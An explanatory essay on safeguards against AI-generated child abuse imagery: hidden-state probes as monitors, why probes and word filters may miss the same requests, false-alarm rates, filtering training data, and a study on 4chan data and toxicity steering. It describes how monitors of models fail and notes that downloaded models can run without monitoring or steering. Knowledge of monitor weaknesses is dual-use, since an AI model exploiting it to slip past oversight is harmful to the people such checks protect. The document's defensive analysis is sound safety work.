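The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to remove it, identified 3,440 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Developers therefore have good reason to look for safeguards beyond filters that check only the words of a request.

Developers could run a probe on the model's hidden states and send requests that score above a cutoff to a slower check or a human reviewer. If the model represents harm in a way that is largely independent of wording, the probe should catch abusive requests that a word filter misses. It could also catch requests that the model represents as harmful but would still answer, since the probe doesn't depend on whether the model refuses.

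If the probe has learned only alarming words and typical phrasing, it will fail on new cases, as the probes that Wang and colleagues trained did on unfamiliar malicious requests. It would then add little to a word filter. Suppose that a filter and a probe each miss 10% of abusive requests. If their misses are unrelated, the share that gets past both is:

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1%

If the word filter and the probe rely on the same words, they will miss the same requests, and the share missed stays at 10%. Each would get the same benchmark score whether or not they missed the same requests, so developers should measure how many of the word filter's misses the probe catches. A probe with a mediocre overall score could be worth having if it caught many of them.

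False alarms are also a problem, because most requests are innocent. If 100 of every million requests are abusive, a probe that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others will raise 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred will be correct. Some of the probes that Tsatsos trained flagged up to 3% of everyday instructions, which would triple the number of false alarms. Suspending accounts or calling the police based only on such alarms would harm many innocent people, including survivors seeking help and parents with medical questions. The alarms could still be useful as a reason to look more closely.

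A developer who thinks that models understand nothing can still use most of the safeguards in the Grok case. X could limit who used the editing feature and stop pictures from automatically appearing in public. A separate program can check a finished picture however the generator made it. The concept view gives developers one more place to look for warning signs, but they should use the other safeguards whichever view they hold.

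### Filtering the training data

Developers can also remove harmful material before they train a model. Salvaggio notes that OpenAI removed pornographic images from the training data of its image generator DALL-E, and Mojica-Hanke and colleagues advise developers to make sure that their data contain no illegal images. The case for removal is strongest for images of real child abuse. These are records of crimes against actual children, so removing them would be right even if it did not change what a model could generate.

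Filtering also has a practical advantage over monitoring. Anyone who downloads a model can run it without the developer's monitor, but can't so easily add knowledge the model never acquired. They can still train the model further, though, so filtering doesn't guarantee safety.

For text, a serious counterargument is that if models form concepts by predicting text, one that has never read anything hateful has had little chance to learn what makes text hateful. Kenneth Li, who led the first Othello-GPT study, tested this idea with Yida Chen and other colleagues in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025). They trained language models with about a billion parameters on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, and added text from 4chan, a forum notorious for abusive posts. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0 to 25%.

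As that share rose, the models' internal representation of toxicity became less entangled with other things. When representations are entangled, steering a model away from toxicity also removes other information. Suppose the direction for toxicity is (1, 0) and the direction for discussing child abuse at all is (0.8, 0.6). The model represents a survivor's account, which isn't toxic but scores 5 for the topic, as (4, 3). If developers suppress toxicity by setting the first number to 0, the representation becomes (0, 3), and its score for the topic falls from 5 to 0 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. The model loses much of its information about the topic. If the topic's direction were (0.1, 0.995) instead, the same change would reduce the score only from 5 to about 4.95.

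Without steering, models trained on more 4chan text wrote more toxic text. But when the researchers steered the models away from toxicity, those trained on a moderate amount of 4chan text balanced low toxicity and general ability better than the model trained only on C4. Results were best with about 10% 4chan text and got worse with larger shares.

This is good evidence that filtering can have a drawback, but it doesn't show that developers should stop filtering. The models were small, and insults on a forum are a different kind of harm from the abuse of a child. The benefit also depended on steering. People who download a model can leave the steering out, and their model would then be more toxic than if the developer had filtered its data. A company that runs its model only on its own servers has more reason to consider the trade-off than one that publishes the weights.

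The experiment also gives no one a reason to train on images of abuse. It is more relevant to writing that explains abuse, such as survivors' testimony, medical guidance and court judgments. A filter that removed every document containing alarming words would discard much of this writing, but would keep a story that portrays a starving child as well cared for. Researchers could measure the effect of losing the explanatory writing by training two small language models on data that are otherwise identical, one with it and one without, and testing both on new cases of neglect described in ordinary words.
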